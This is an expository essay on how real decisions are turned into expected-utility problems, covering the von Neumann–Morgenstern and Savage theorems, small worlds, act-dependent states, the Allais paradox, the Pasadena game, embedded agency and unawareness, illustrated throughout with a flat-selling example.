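# Turning real decisions into expected-utility problems: what is unsolved, and where decision theory for embedded agents stands

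## What must be supplied before expected utility theory can recommend anything?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Expected utility theory is the leading account of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, the agent should assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, weight each utility by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the largest weighted sum. Economists use the theory to explain the demand for insurance, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of practical rationality.

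Expected utility theory ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. Outside gambling, decisions rarely come in this form. A person may have to decide whether to accept a buyer's offer, or whether to use an egg that may be rotten. Before the theory can rank the options, someone has to describe each one as a lottery. Doing so involves several separate problems, some of which have no accepted solution. These problems are hardest for an embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it acts on and which other parts of that world can predict, copy or model.

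### Lotteries and the theorem about them

An outcome is a description of how things turn out, complete in every respect the agent cares about. A lottery over a finite set of outcomes is a function p that gives each outcome x a probability p(x); none of these is negative, and they sum to 1. Mixing two lotteries p and q with weight α produces a third, αp + (1 − α)q, in which the agent faces p with probability α and q otherwise. Mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.6, for example, gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A utility function u assigns a real number to each outcome, and the expected utility of p is

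EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x), summed over all outcomes x.

Why rank lotteries by this sum and not, say, by their worst outcome? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences alone. Write p ≽ q when the agent finds p at least as good as q, and p ∼ q when the agent is indifferent, so that each is at least as good as the other. Their four axioms, in a common modern form, are these:

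- Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one: αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q for some α between 0 and 1.
- Independence: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare every pair of options. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began, with less money. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble containing it if its chance were small enough. People who object that they would never risk death for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's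 *Decision Theory* (2015) points out. Independence means that whatever two lotteries have in common should make no difference to which is better.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q). The main idea of the proof is to replace each outcome with an equally good gamble between the best outcome b and the worst outcome w. By continuity, every outcome x has such a gamble; let u(x) be the chance of b in it. By independence, replacing the outcomes in a lottery p with these gambles leaves the lottery as good as before. Only b and w then remain, and the chance of b is Σ p(x) · u(x). A higher chance of b is better, so lotteries are ranked by this sum.

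The same construction shows how far preferences determine u. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. Any two utility functions u and u′ for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0, the same kind of formula that relates Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful, but it is not meaningful to say that one outcome has twice as much utility as another, or to compare one person's utility with another's.

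*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both the existence and uniqueness parts of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. A formal proof must also state every input. In Li's definitions, the agent's preferences relate functions from outcomes to numbers, and no term represents an act, a time or a physical situation. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows its account of the theorem with the remark that "we do not yet really have a decision theory".

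### Savage's version

The most obvious missing input is a source for the probabilities. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954) derives them from preference. Savage starts from states, which are ways the world might be in respects the agent does not control, and outcomes, which he calls consequences. An act is a function from states to outcomes. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the function that takes "good" to a six-egg omelet and "rotten" to no omelet and five wasted eggs. Breaking it into a saucer first is a different function, whose outcomes both include a saucer to wash.

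Preferences now run over acts, and Savage's axioms constrain them. The best known axiom is the sure-thing principle, his counterpart of independence. It says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. Savage proves from the axioms that there is a single probability function P on states, and a utility function u that can be rescaled as before, such that the agent prefers acts with higher Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

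A person's probabilities can be inferred from her choices between bets. Suppose she can choose between a prize if house prices rise and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent when 60 of the balls are red, her probability for a rise is 0.6. The method works only if the prize is worth the same to her in every state. Someone who would lose her job in a falling market might want the money more in that case, and her bets would then reflect her needs as well as her beliefs. One of Savage's axioms excludes this. His theorem also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including many that don't correspond to any act a person could carry out.

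### Selling a flat

A seller has an offer of 300,000 for her flat. She can accept it or wait. If she waits, she thinks she will get 330,000 with probability 0.6 and 270,000 with probability 0.4.

| | Prices rise (0.6) | Prices fall (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 300 | 300 |
| Wait | 330 | 270 |

If her utility is linear in money, waiting is worth 0.6 × 330 + 0.4 × 270 = 306, which is more than 300, so she should wait.

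The arithmetic takes a few seconds, but it depends on many inputs that someone had to choose, starting with the utilities. If 270 has utility 0 and 330 has utility 1, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6. Under linear utility, the offer of 300 has utility 0.5, so the seller should wait. But a seller who owes the bank 290 may well assign 300 a utility of 0.7, in which case she should take the offer. The VNM theorem is consistent with either utility function and doesn't determine which one this seller has.

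Someone must also list the options. The table has two rows because its author listed two. If the buyer would go to 310 when asked, the best option is to ask, which is not in the table.

The choice of states is just as open. The table might need a third state, in which no buyer turns up and she has to accept 240 for the flat. If the probabilities of a rise, a fall and no buyer are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, waiting is worth exactly 300 and loses its advantage. Even with the original two states, the outcomes are bare sums of money, and if waiting costs 7 in interest and charges, its value drops from 306 to 299. The two options also tie when the chance of a rise is 0.5, so a modest error in the estimate of 0.6 could reverse the advice.

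The last item, the claim that waiting gives a 0.6 chance of 330 and a 0.4 chance of 270, is the easiest to miss. Even if 0.6 is a good forecast for flats in the district, the seller needs the probability that she will get 330 if she waits. That may be lower, because buyers may distrust a flat that has been on the market for months. If it is 0.45, waiting is worth 297. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives a similar case about whether to spend a year living on a boat. If choosing to live on the boat makes it more likely that the boat is seaworthy, the unconditional probability of seaworthiness gives the wrong weights.

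Savage saw a version of this difficulty. His cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, and then the act has no definite outcome in the state "rotten". He replied that the cook should use four states instead of two, combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. He thought it obvious that this works in general, though he allowed that a thorough analysis "might not be trivial". The seller can likewise split "prices rise" according to whether buyers would shun her flat if she waited. But the states then include facts about what would happen if she waited, so she must still work out what waiting leads to in order to assign the probabilities.

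Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, complain that too little attention is given to how decisions are translated into states and outcomes. People describe their decisions in sentences such as "the broker recommends a purchase of IBM". The analyst translates these sentences, usually without discussion, and more than one translation is possible. They cite a result by Grabiszewski that any finite problem in Savage's form can be redescribed, with other states, so that the agent is an expected utility maximiser, provided that preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition. The claim that a person maximises expected utility therefore excludes very little until someone fixes what the states and outcomes mean. Savage could offer no general criteria for choosing what he called small worlds, the simplified descriptions that people use.

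### Three questions

*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, sorts the material into three questions. How should an agent score a lottery? Which lottery does each option have? And how should choices made at different times fit together? For a single choice the first two fit into one line:

choose the option a in A for which V(L(a)) is greatest.

Here A is the set of options, L is the rule that attaches a lottery to each option, and V is the rule that scores lotteries. If an agent accepts the VNM axioms, V is expected utility, but the axioms don't constrain A or L. L depends on what the essay calls a supposition rule, which specifies what else to treat as different when the agent supposes that it takes an option. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) all maximise expected utility but use different supposition rules.

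The long dispute over the axioms is therefore mostly a dispute about scoring. Its most famous exhibit comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One of 100 numbered tickets will decide the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, but no utility function is consistent with both preferences. The first requires 0.34·u(2400) to exceed 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires the reverse. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair have the same outcome, so holding both preferences violates independence.

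Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, examined whether people who violate the axioms are making a mistake. They asked subjects about the axioms as well as about gambles, and let them revise answers that conflicted. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, about 70% of violations were intentional. What people endorse on reflection doesn't necessarily settle what is rational, but this result makes the violations hard to dismiss as slips.

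Some theorists have built scoring rules for such people. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, the seller's gamble scores 270 + 0.36 × 60 = 291.6, so she should accept the 300. An expected utility maximiser with the same table would refuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces the main rivals to expected utility theory to four sources: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A rival that allows imprecise probabilities scores a set of distributions where the VNM theorem has one, but someone must still specify the set for each option.

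The third question arises when the seller decides today to hold out for 320, but next month sees no such offer coming and wants to take 290. Savage treated the problem as a single choice in which the seller picks a whole plan now, such as "wait, and accept anything above 310". That tells her how to write the options down, but gives her no reason to stick to the plan if she later wants to depart from it.

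Separating the questions is useful, but their answers constrain one another. In a proof that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out among the arguments for expected utility, Peter Hammond (1988) showed that agents who use other scoring rules must over time either be inconsistent or care about something besides consequences. A view about the third question can therefore be used to argue about the first. The seller cannot learn from either answer what will happen to her flat if she waits.

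The phrase "decision theory" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes a framework for representing an agent's beliefs and preferences from a rule for choosing. The VNM and Savage theories are frameworks, as is Richard Jeffrey's, which puts acts, states and outcomes in one space of propositions. EDT and CDT are rules, and either can be used within Jeffrey's framework. The distinction matters because a representation theorem takes preferences as input, so a seller who already had a complete ranking of all lotteries would learn nothing from it about this one. Its practical use is to extend her judgements about simple gambles to complicated ones, and she must have specified the lotteries before she can apply it.

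### Alexei and Emmy

The seller could fill in her table because she pictured herself outside the housing market, acting on it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines that picture through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head and is unsure only which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. His options are the buttons. Each game he considers possible determines what every sequence of presses would do, so his probabilities over games give him a lottery for every option.

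Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed her choices into, because which action she takes is itself a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, whereas standard Bayesian reasoning starts with many complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence contradicts. Because she is made of the same material as everything else, she can reason about her own workings and change them, and the world may contain copies of her.

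Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. The best-known formal example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so it could not exist in any world it considers. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kinds of parts as their environment. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these features are closely connected. For example, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and if there are copies, it is unclear where the agent's outputs end.

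Everyone is in Emmy's position, yet people still sell flats sensibly. For an ordinary sale, Alexei's picture is a good approximation, because house prices don't depend on how one owner deliberates. The approximation fails if the buyer has studied the seller, predicted whether she will wait, and based his future offers on that prediction. Because the prediction is already made, it seems to be a state of the world that belongs in a column of her table. But it is also a prediction of which row she will choose, so she can no longer fill in the columns without considering what she will do.

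## How finely must states and outcomes be described?

The seller's table would have a fault even if nobody had predicted her choice. Each cell contains only a sum of money and leaves out anything that happens after the sale. Suppose she wants the money for another flat, and in half the cases where prices rise, someone else buys that flat while she waits. Missing out on it is as bad for her as losing 30. The cell marked 330 is then worth 330 half the time and 300 the other half, which averages 315. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 315 + 0.4 × 270 = 297, so she should accept the 300. The chance of a rise has not changed and no entry in the original table was false, but the table was too coarse to show that she might lose the flat.

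The table is what Savage called a small world. His grand world is a description that omits nothing the agent cares about. A small world groups the grand world's states into sets and treats each set as a single state, so it ignores some distinctions between states but leaves no state out. For example, if someone is concerned only with the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the one-egg world. In the world that describes all twelve eggs, it covers 2¹¹ = 2048 states, because each of the other eleven eggs can be good or rotten.

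Small-world outcomes are less simple. In one of Savage's examples, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1000, or keep his money. Each choice has a certain outcome in the small world, but how good that outcome is depends on facts the small world leaves out. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm. Any car is a bad buy if illness in the family will soon leave him short of money, and a good buy if inflation is coming. "Owns the convertible" is therefore a gamble, and in the grand world it is an act, a function from finer states to finer outcomes. Savage concluded that an outcome in the strict sense is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

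Always using the grand world does not avoid the difficulty, because it would require choosing, once and for all, a plan for the rest of one's life that covers every contingency. Savage thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan in this way. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, adds that the grand world is hard even to define. If it is a model, it must leave something out, but any detail could matter to some decision, so there is no principled way to choose which details to omit.

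### Consistent preferences, wrong probabilities

A coarse small world could still summarize the grand world faithfully. Savage called a small world a microcosm if the agent's preferences within it satisfy his axioms and yield probabilities and utilities that match those of the grand world. He proved that if the axioms hold, the grand-world expected utility of a small-world outcome always serves as its utility, just as 315 did for the seller's cell. Even then, the probabilities can fail to match, in which case he called the small world a pseudo-microcosm.

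For example, suppose the seller thinks a rise in prices has probability 0.6, and she considers bets that pay a fixed cash prize. Cash buys less housing after a rise, so the prize is worth 20 to her if prices rise and 30 if they fall. A bet on a rise is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, and a bet on a fall is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12. She is indifferent between the bets, so an observer who infers her probabilities from her choices will conclude that she gives a rise a probability of 0.5. Her preferences would violate Savage's axioms if the prize were good in one state and bad in another, but they need not if it is good in both states by different amounts.

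In general, let h be a better small-world outcome and g a worse one. The probability that an observer would infer for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P and E are the probability and expectation of the grand world. Q therefore reflects how much the prize matters when B occurs, as well as how likely B is. For the seller it is 0.6 × 20 / 24 = 0.5. Q equals P only if the expected difference between the two outcomes is the same whatever B is. In Savage's own illustration, the grand-world states are the points of a square and the small-world states are its vertical lines. If the value of the prize varies over the square, Q gives more weight to the lines along which the prize has a higher average value.

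This does not lead to bad choices if the seller uses Q throughout. The prize has a small-world utility of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24, and 0.5 × 24 gives 12, the correct value of the bet. But she can choose badly if she combines numbers from different descriptions. If she takes 0.6 from a reliable forecast and multiplies it by 24, she gets 14.4, and she will prefer the bet to a certain 13 even though the bet is worth only 12. Anyone who gets probabilities from a forecaster and utilities from their own coarse preferences runs this risk.

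Drechsler describes the mismatch as a conflict between two ways of calculating the same probability, using a refined version of the omelet problem from Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986). The cook's guest can taste whether eggs are fresh, so the state "good" divides into "good and fresh" and "good and stale". If each has probability 1/6, "good" should have probability 1/3. But the cook's choices among coarse acts may imply a different probability. Shafer objected that nobody can verify that the two probabilities agree, since this would require the probabilities of the grand world.

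Savage conceded much of this. If the small world contains a better and a worse outcome whose values never vary across grand-world states, the small-world and grand-world probabilities must agree, but identifying such outcomes requires considering the grand world itself. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but called his lack of a usable test "ground for caution". He was most confident about lotteries, because the number on a ticket drawn from a drum doesn't affect the rest of a person's life unless someone has bet on it. House prices are different because they affect much of the rest of the seller's life.

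### States that depend on the act

A poor choice of states can also mislead someone who has described every outcome correctly. The standard example is from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A driver parks in a rough area, and a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. She has heard that people who refuse come back to a broken windscreen, while those who pay find their cars intact. A new windscreen costs $400.

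| | Windscreen broken | Not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −410 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Refusing is better by $10 in each column. By the principle of dominance, she should choose an act whose outcome is better in every state, so she should refuse. This is terrible advice, because paying makes the first column very unlikely and refusing makes it nearly certain. Savage's formula doesn't help, because it gives each column the same probability in every row, so refusing comes out $10 ahead whatever probabilities she chooses.

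The driver can repair the table by using states that her choice does not influence, such as whether the man is the sort who carries out his threats:

| | Carries out threats | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −10 | −10 |
| Refuse | −400 | 0 |

Now neither act dominates, and she should pay if the probability of the first state is above 1/40. But to draw up this table, she had to know how a broken windscreen depends on whether she pays, which the first table didn't show.

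Jeffrey's theory lets her keep the original columns. It values an act A by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · V(A & S), summed over all states S,

where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that she does A. With the probability of a broken windscreen near 0 if she pays and near 1 if she refuses, paying is worth about −10 and refusing about −400. The formula also gives the same answer at every level of detail, because V(A & S) is itself an average over finer possibilities. For the seller, 0.6 × 315 + 0.4 × 270 and 0.3 × 330 + 0.3 × 300 + 0.4 × 270 both come to 297. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, accordingly credits Jeffrey with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds".

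Jeffrey's formula solves only part of the problem. The seller's coarse and fine valuations agree as long as both come from the same underlying probabilities and utilities. But if she has never thought about the other flat, she will write 330 in the cell, and using the formula will not correct that number. There is also a dispute about supposition rules, over whether the formula should use P(S | A), which measures what the act is evidence for.

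Causal decision theory also has trouble with coarse descriptions. In David Lewis's version, the agent averages over dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains Lewis's notion of a rich set of states, in which the act and the state together describe the outcome so fully that adding a dependency hypothesis would not change its value. The seller's two states are not rich, because the value of waiting while prices rise depends on whether waiting would make her lose the other flat. Joyce has argued that Lewis's theory fails to apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, accepts this objection and proposes a variant of Lewis's theory to meet it. The variant uses causal models, which represent explicitly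 which variables influence which.

### Giving up some of the theory's authority

Other writers keep the formula but claim less for it. For Shafer, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. In the seller's table, waiting is likened to holding a ticket on a draw from an urn of 100 balls, 60 of them red. The ticket pays 330 if the ball is red and 270 otherwise. A friend can attack the analogy by pointing out that drawing a red ball would not make the seller's next flat more expensive. On this view, the seller constructs a small world to make an argument, and she doesn't need a grand world to justify it. Shafer gives up the claim that rationality always requires maximising expected utility. He accepts that the analogy is sometimes poor and a different kind of argument is better, and he offers no formula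 for deciding when.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, keeps the axioms but restricts where they apply. He compares them to Euclid's, which work for a triangle in a field but not for one covering a large part of the globe, whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Savage's axioms require only that choices be consistent with one another. Binmore thinks consistency is worth having when the agent has first worked out how she would react to anything she might learn. The seller would ask herself what chance of a rise she would give after a cut in interest rates, or after a neighbour's flat sold for 280. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they fit together. She can then deduce from them the probabilities she holds before any news. After that, she can use Bayes' rule, the usual formula for revising probabilities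 in the light of evidence, to recover her answers instead of remembering them all.

This suggests that a description is fine enough if no news that could arrive would make her want another column. That test is very demanding, and Binmore himself says that scientists could never pass it because they cannot guess what states later theories will distinguish. The separate problem of unforeseen possibilities concerns what an agent should do when something happens that is not on her list.

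Binmore presents the restriction as Savage's own, quoting him as saying that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. Savage used those words about trying to plan a whole life in detail. He proposed cutting problems down until the theory applied, and offered no second theory for whatever was left. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore reads the second half of Savage's book as an attempt at such a theory. But in his 1971 preface, Savage describes that half as an attempt to justify the standard statistical methods of the day, and admits that it failed. The restriction to small worlds may still be right, but it has to rest on Binmore's own arguments.

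Drechsler looks for rules that would apply where Savage's do not. In one of her models, an act assigns a set of possible outcomes to each state, whereas Savage's acts assign exactly one. If people dislike this extra uncertainty and the status quo is free of it, they will tend to stay with the status quo, as experiments have often found. Savage would have told them to divide the states until each had one outcome, but Drechsler replies that they cannot always do so.

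### When are two outcomes the same?

Describing outcomes more finely can also make preferences that seemed to violate the axioms consistent with them. In the Allais lotteries, no utility function fits the usual choices, L2 over L1 and L3 over L4, if $0 counts as the same outcome wherever it occurs. But someone who draws the losing ticket in L1 has given up a certain $2400 and may regret it. Suppose $2500 has utility 1, $2400 has 0.96, and an ordinary $0 has 0, but $0 after giving up a certainty has −0.5. Then L2 is worth 0.96 and L1 about 0.959, while L3 is worth 0.33 and L4 about 0.326, so the usual choices maximise expected utility.

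In *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, Megiddo (2011) takes this approach to its limit and treats every possible ending of a decision as a different outcome. In one of his examples, a person can quit with nothing or let someone toss a coin. If the coin is tossed, she must choose before seeing the result whether to quit with nothing or bet $100 on heads. Most people would not feel the same about the three ways she can quit with $0. She may quit before the toss and never learn how the coin would have landed, or quit after it and discover that she would have won, or that she would have lost.

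Fairness can also be a reason to describe outcomes more finely. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that someone with one indivisible good and two equally deserving claimants, A and B, may prefer tossing a coin to giving the good to either outright. If she is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B, the independence axiom requires her to be indifferent between either option and the coin toss. She can keep her preference for the toss and satisfy the axiom by treating "A gets it" and "A gets it after a fair draw" as different outcomes.

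If outcomes are described too finely, no choices will count as violating the axioms. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives the example of Maurice. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are cyclic unless staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. If Maurice may always draw such a distinction, no set of choices can violate transitivity.

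Broome replied with the rule that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. In the Allais case, if it is rational to find getting nothing worse after giving up a sure prize, the outcomes differ and the choices are consistent with independence. If it is not rational, the outcomes count as the same and the best defense of the choices fails.

The rule gives the axioms content again, but it requires someone to say which preferences are rational in themselves. Many economists and philosophers, following Hume, hold that no preference is irrational except through inconsistency or false belief. Broome accepted the requirement and argued that Humeans need such judgements too. Lara Buchak raises a different objection in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), which is that a person may choose L2 because she cares about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out as a whole,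 without expecting $0 to feel any worse when she gets it. Writing regret into the outcome would then misstate her reason. Buchak's objection seems right for some people. The redescription is accurate only if the agent would say that the outcome is worse.

Megiddo acknowledges another problem. The VNM axioms apply to every lottery over the outcomes, but if an outcome's description includes its having had a 1% chance of happening, a lottery that gives it a 50% chance is impossible. If the axioms cover only the possible lotteries, the utility function may no longer be unique. Savage's theory faces the same objection, since it requires an act that yields "nothing, after giving up a certain $2400" in every state, including those in which no certain payment was offered.

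Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let utility depend on both what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. For instance, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let a patient die whom the drug would have saved. They prove that such preferences satisfy the VNM axioms when defined over complete lists of actual and counterfactual results. If only actual results are considered, the same preferences can violate transitivity, because an option's value depends on the alternatives to it. The theorem requires the agent to rank every possible policy, including "oracle" policies that respond to what would have happened and that nobody could carry out.

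The same paper answers a critic's example in which such a utility function seems absurd. A player of Russian roulette can choose a 5/6 or a 6/7 chance of survival. If being saved by the second option counts half as much as being saved by the first, and the two results are independent, the first option has the higher expected utility, by 1/21. Koch and colleagues keep the numbers but change the story to a judge who can release defendants or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent rearrest for about 14% of defendants and cause it for about 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release, even though more people are then rearrested. The axioms permit both preferences, so deciding which is reasonable takes a judgement about what matters in roulette and in court. This is close to the position Broome defended.

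### Deriving the states from the agent's own sentences

Broome's rule restricts only outcomes. Grabiszewski's theorem suggests that this is not enough, because the theorem represents the agent as an expected utility maximiser by changing only the states. Suppose that in the Allais choices $0 remains a single outcome with utility 0, but the subject suspects that the draw for L1 is rigged and that her chance of nothing is 2 in 100 instead of 1. With the utilities used above for $2500 and $2400, L1 is worth 0.954, so she again prefers the certain $2400, which is worth 0.96. An experimenter who assumes a fair draw will record a violation of independence that would disappear if he added a state in which the draw is rigged.

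Blume and colleagues respond by starting from the words a person uses to describe her problem. They assume a finite list of tests, statements that may be true or false, and a finite list of basic choices, but at this stage no states or outcomes. She ranks programs of the form "if t then a, else b", where t is a test and a and b are basic choices or other programs. The seller's tests might include "the agent forecasts a rise" and "the other flat is still for sale", and one of her programs would be "if the other flat is still for sale then accept, else wait".

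The main axiom replaces independence. If two lists of programs result in the same basic choices, counting repetitions, however the tests turn out, then the agent must not prefer every program on the first list to its partner on the second. From this and some further conditions, Blume and colleagues prove that there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that the agent ranks programs by expected utility. Each test corresponds to a set of states, and each program to a Savage act. Blume and colleagues also allow incomplete preferences, in which case the states must include information beyond which tests are true.

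One advantage is that a researcher can check whether a person maximises expected utility without first deciding what that person's states are. Another is that some apparently irrational choices can be explained by a difference between how the person and the experimenter describe the world. If the person treats two sentences as different events and the experimenter treats them as equivalent, her choices may be inconsistent in the experimenter's model but consistent in her own. Blume and colleagues think it would be unfortunate if rationality meant agreeing with the experimenter about the world.

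With this approach, the seller has to decide which tests to list instead of how finely to describe the world. That is progress, because she can write down a list of sentences and a friend can criticise it. But the approach doesn't determine whether the list is long enough. The states it yields are not unique, and to derive them she must already have a ranking of programs. If she omits the test about the other flat, the theorem will still give a utility function that fits her preferences, and she will still wait when she should sell.

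### The Pasadena game

So far, more detail has always been an improvement for an agent who could handle it. With infinitely many outcomes, this fails. The clearest case is the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the outcomes contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected utility. Added in this order, these terms come to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

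But the rules of the game do not require anyone to add them in this order. Take one win followed by two losses each time:

(1 − 1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8) + (1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12) + …

This series contains every term of the first exactly once, but its total is half as large, about 0.35. The wins alone add up to infinity and the losses alone to minus infinity, so by Riemann's rearrangement theorem, the terms can be ordered to give any total.

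The brackets can also be read as the cells of a small world. Suppose one person groups tosses 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on, while another groups tosses 1, 2 and 4, then 3, 6 and 8, and so on. Both correctly work out the average payoff within each cell, and each gets a series of positive terms, whose total does not depend on their order. The first person's total is 0.69 and the second's is 0.35, though both have included every possibility and judged every probability correctly. Splitting the cells into single tosses would return them both to the original series, whose total does depend on order.

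The most direct reply is that utility is bounded. If every outcome's utility lies between −M and M, the outcome on toss n contributes at most M/2ⁿ in absolute value, and the sum is the same in every order. Savage favoured bounded utility for a different reason. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in the eighteenth century that the utility of wealth is its logarithm, which has no upper or lower bound. Under this proposal, a person with a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping it and a coin toss that left him with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million, which Savage found preposterous. He still declined to make boundedness an axiom, because statisticians often find it convenient to let the penalty for an error grow with the square of its size. Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's axioms already imply that utility is bounded, so the Pasadena game cannot arise for an agent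 who satisfies all of them. Those who think value is unbounded, for instance because each additional life saved is worth as much as the last, will see this as a reason to doubt the axioms.

Savage's working rule was to compare only acts that have finite expected utility. This excludes the Pasadena game, but it also rules out some easy comparisons. Nover and Hájek describe an Altadena game that pays one unit more than the Pasadena game however the coin lands. It is plainly better, though neither game has an expectation. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory ranks Altadena higher by averaging the difference between the two games across states, which is always 1. Kenny Easwaran has argued for valuing the Pasadena game at 0.69, because a player's average winnings over a long series of games will very probably be close to that figure. His proposal in effect ignores payoffs beyond a certain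 size and then raises the cut-off, which adds the outcomes in order of size and so restores the original order. But someone offered a single game may have no reason to care about a long series. Colyvan's theory avoids this problem, but it does not settle whether to play at all, because the difference between the Pasadena game and any fixed sum has no expectation either.

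## What if the agent's list of possibilities is incomplete or its concepts are wrong?

The two people who valued the Pasadena game differently agreed on everything that could happen in it, but the seller of the flat may not know everything that could happen in her sale. She may never have considered that no buyer would turn up. This is unawareness, or what Drechsler calls state space uncertainty. She may also have compared several theories of how house prices move, all of them false. Or she may want something that turns out not to exist. For example, if she is saving for a flat in the catchment area of a good school and the council abolishes catchment areas, she can no longer use her preferences to rank flats, however well she predicts the market.

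### When a new possibility comes to mind

Bayes' rule can only move probability among the possibilities already on the list, so it cannot add a column to the seller's table. She began with a probability of 0.6 for a rise and 0.4 for a fall, so she was certain that one or the other would happen, and Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1.

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for extending the list. They define a state as an assignment of one outcome to each act, so two acts and the outcomes 300, 330 and 270 give 3² = 9 conceivable states. The seller gives positive probability to only two, with accepting bringing 300 in both and waiting bringing 330 in one and 270 in the other. When she thinks of having to sell for 240, the number of conceivable states rises to 4² = 16, and she gives a third one positive probability. Discovering a new act instead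 splits each old state according to what the new act would lead to.

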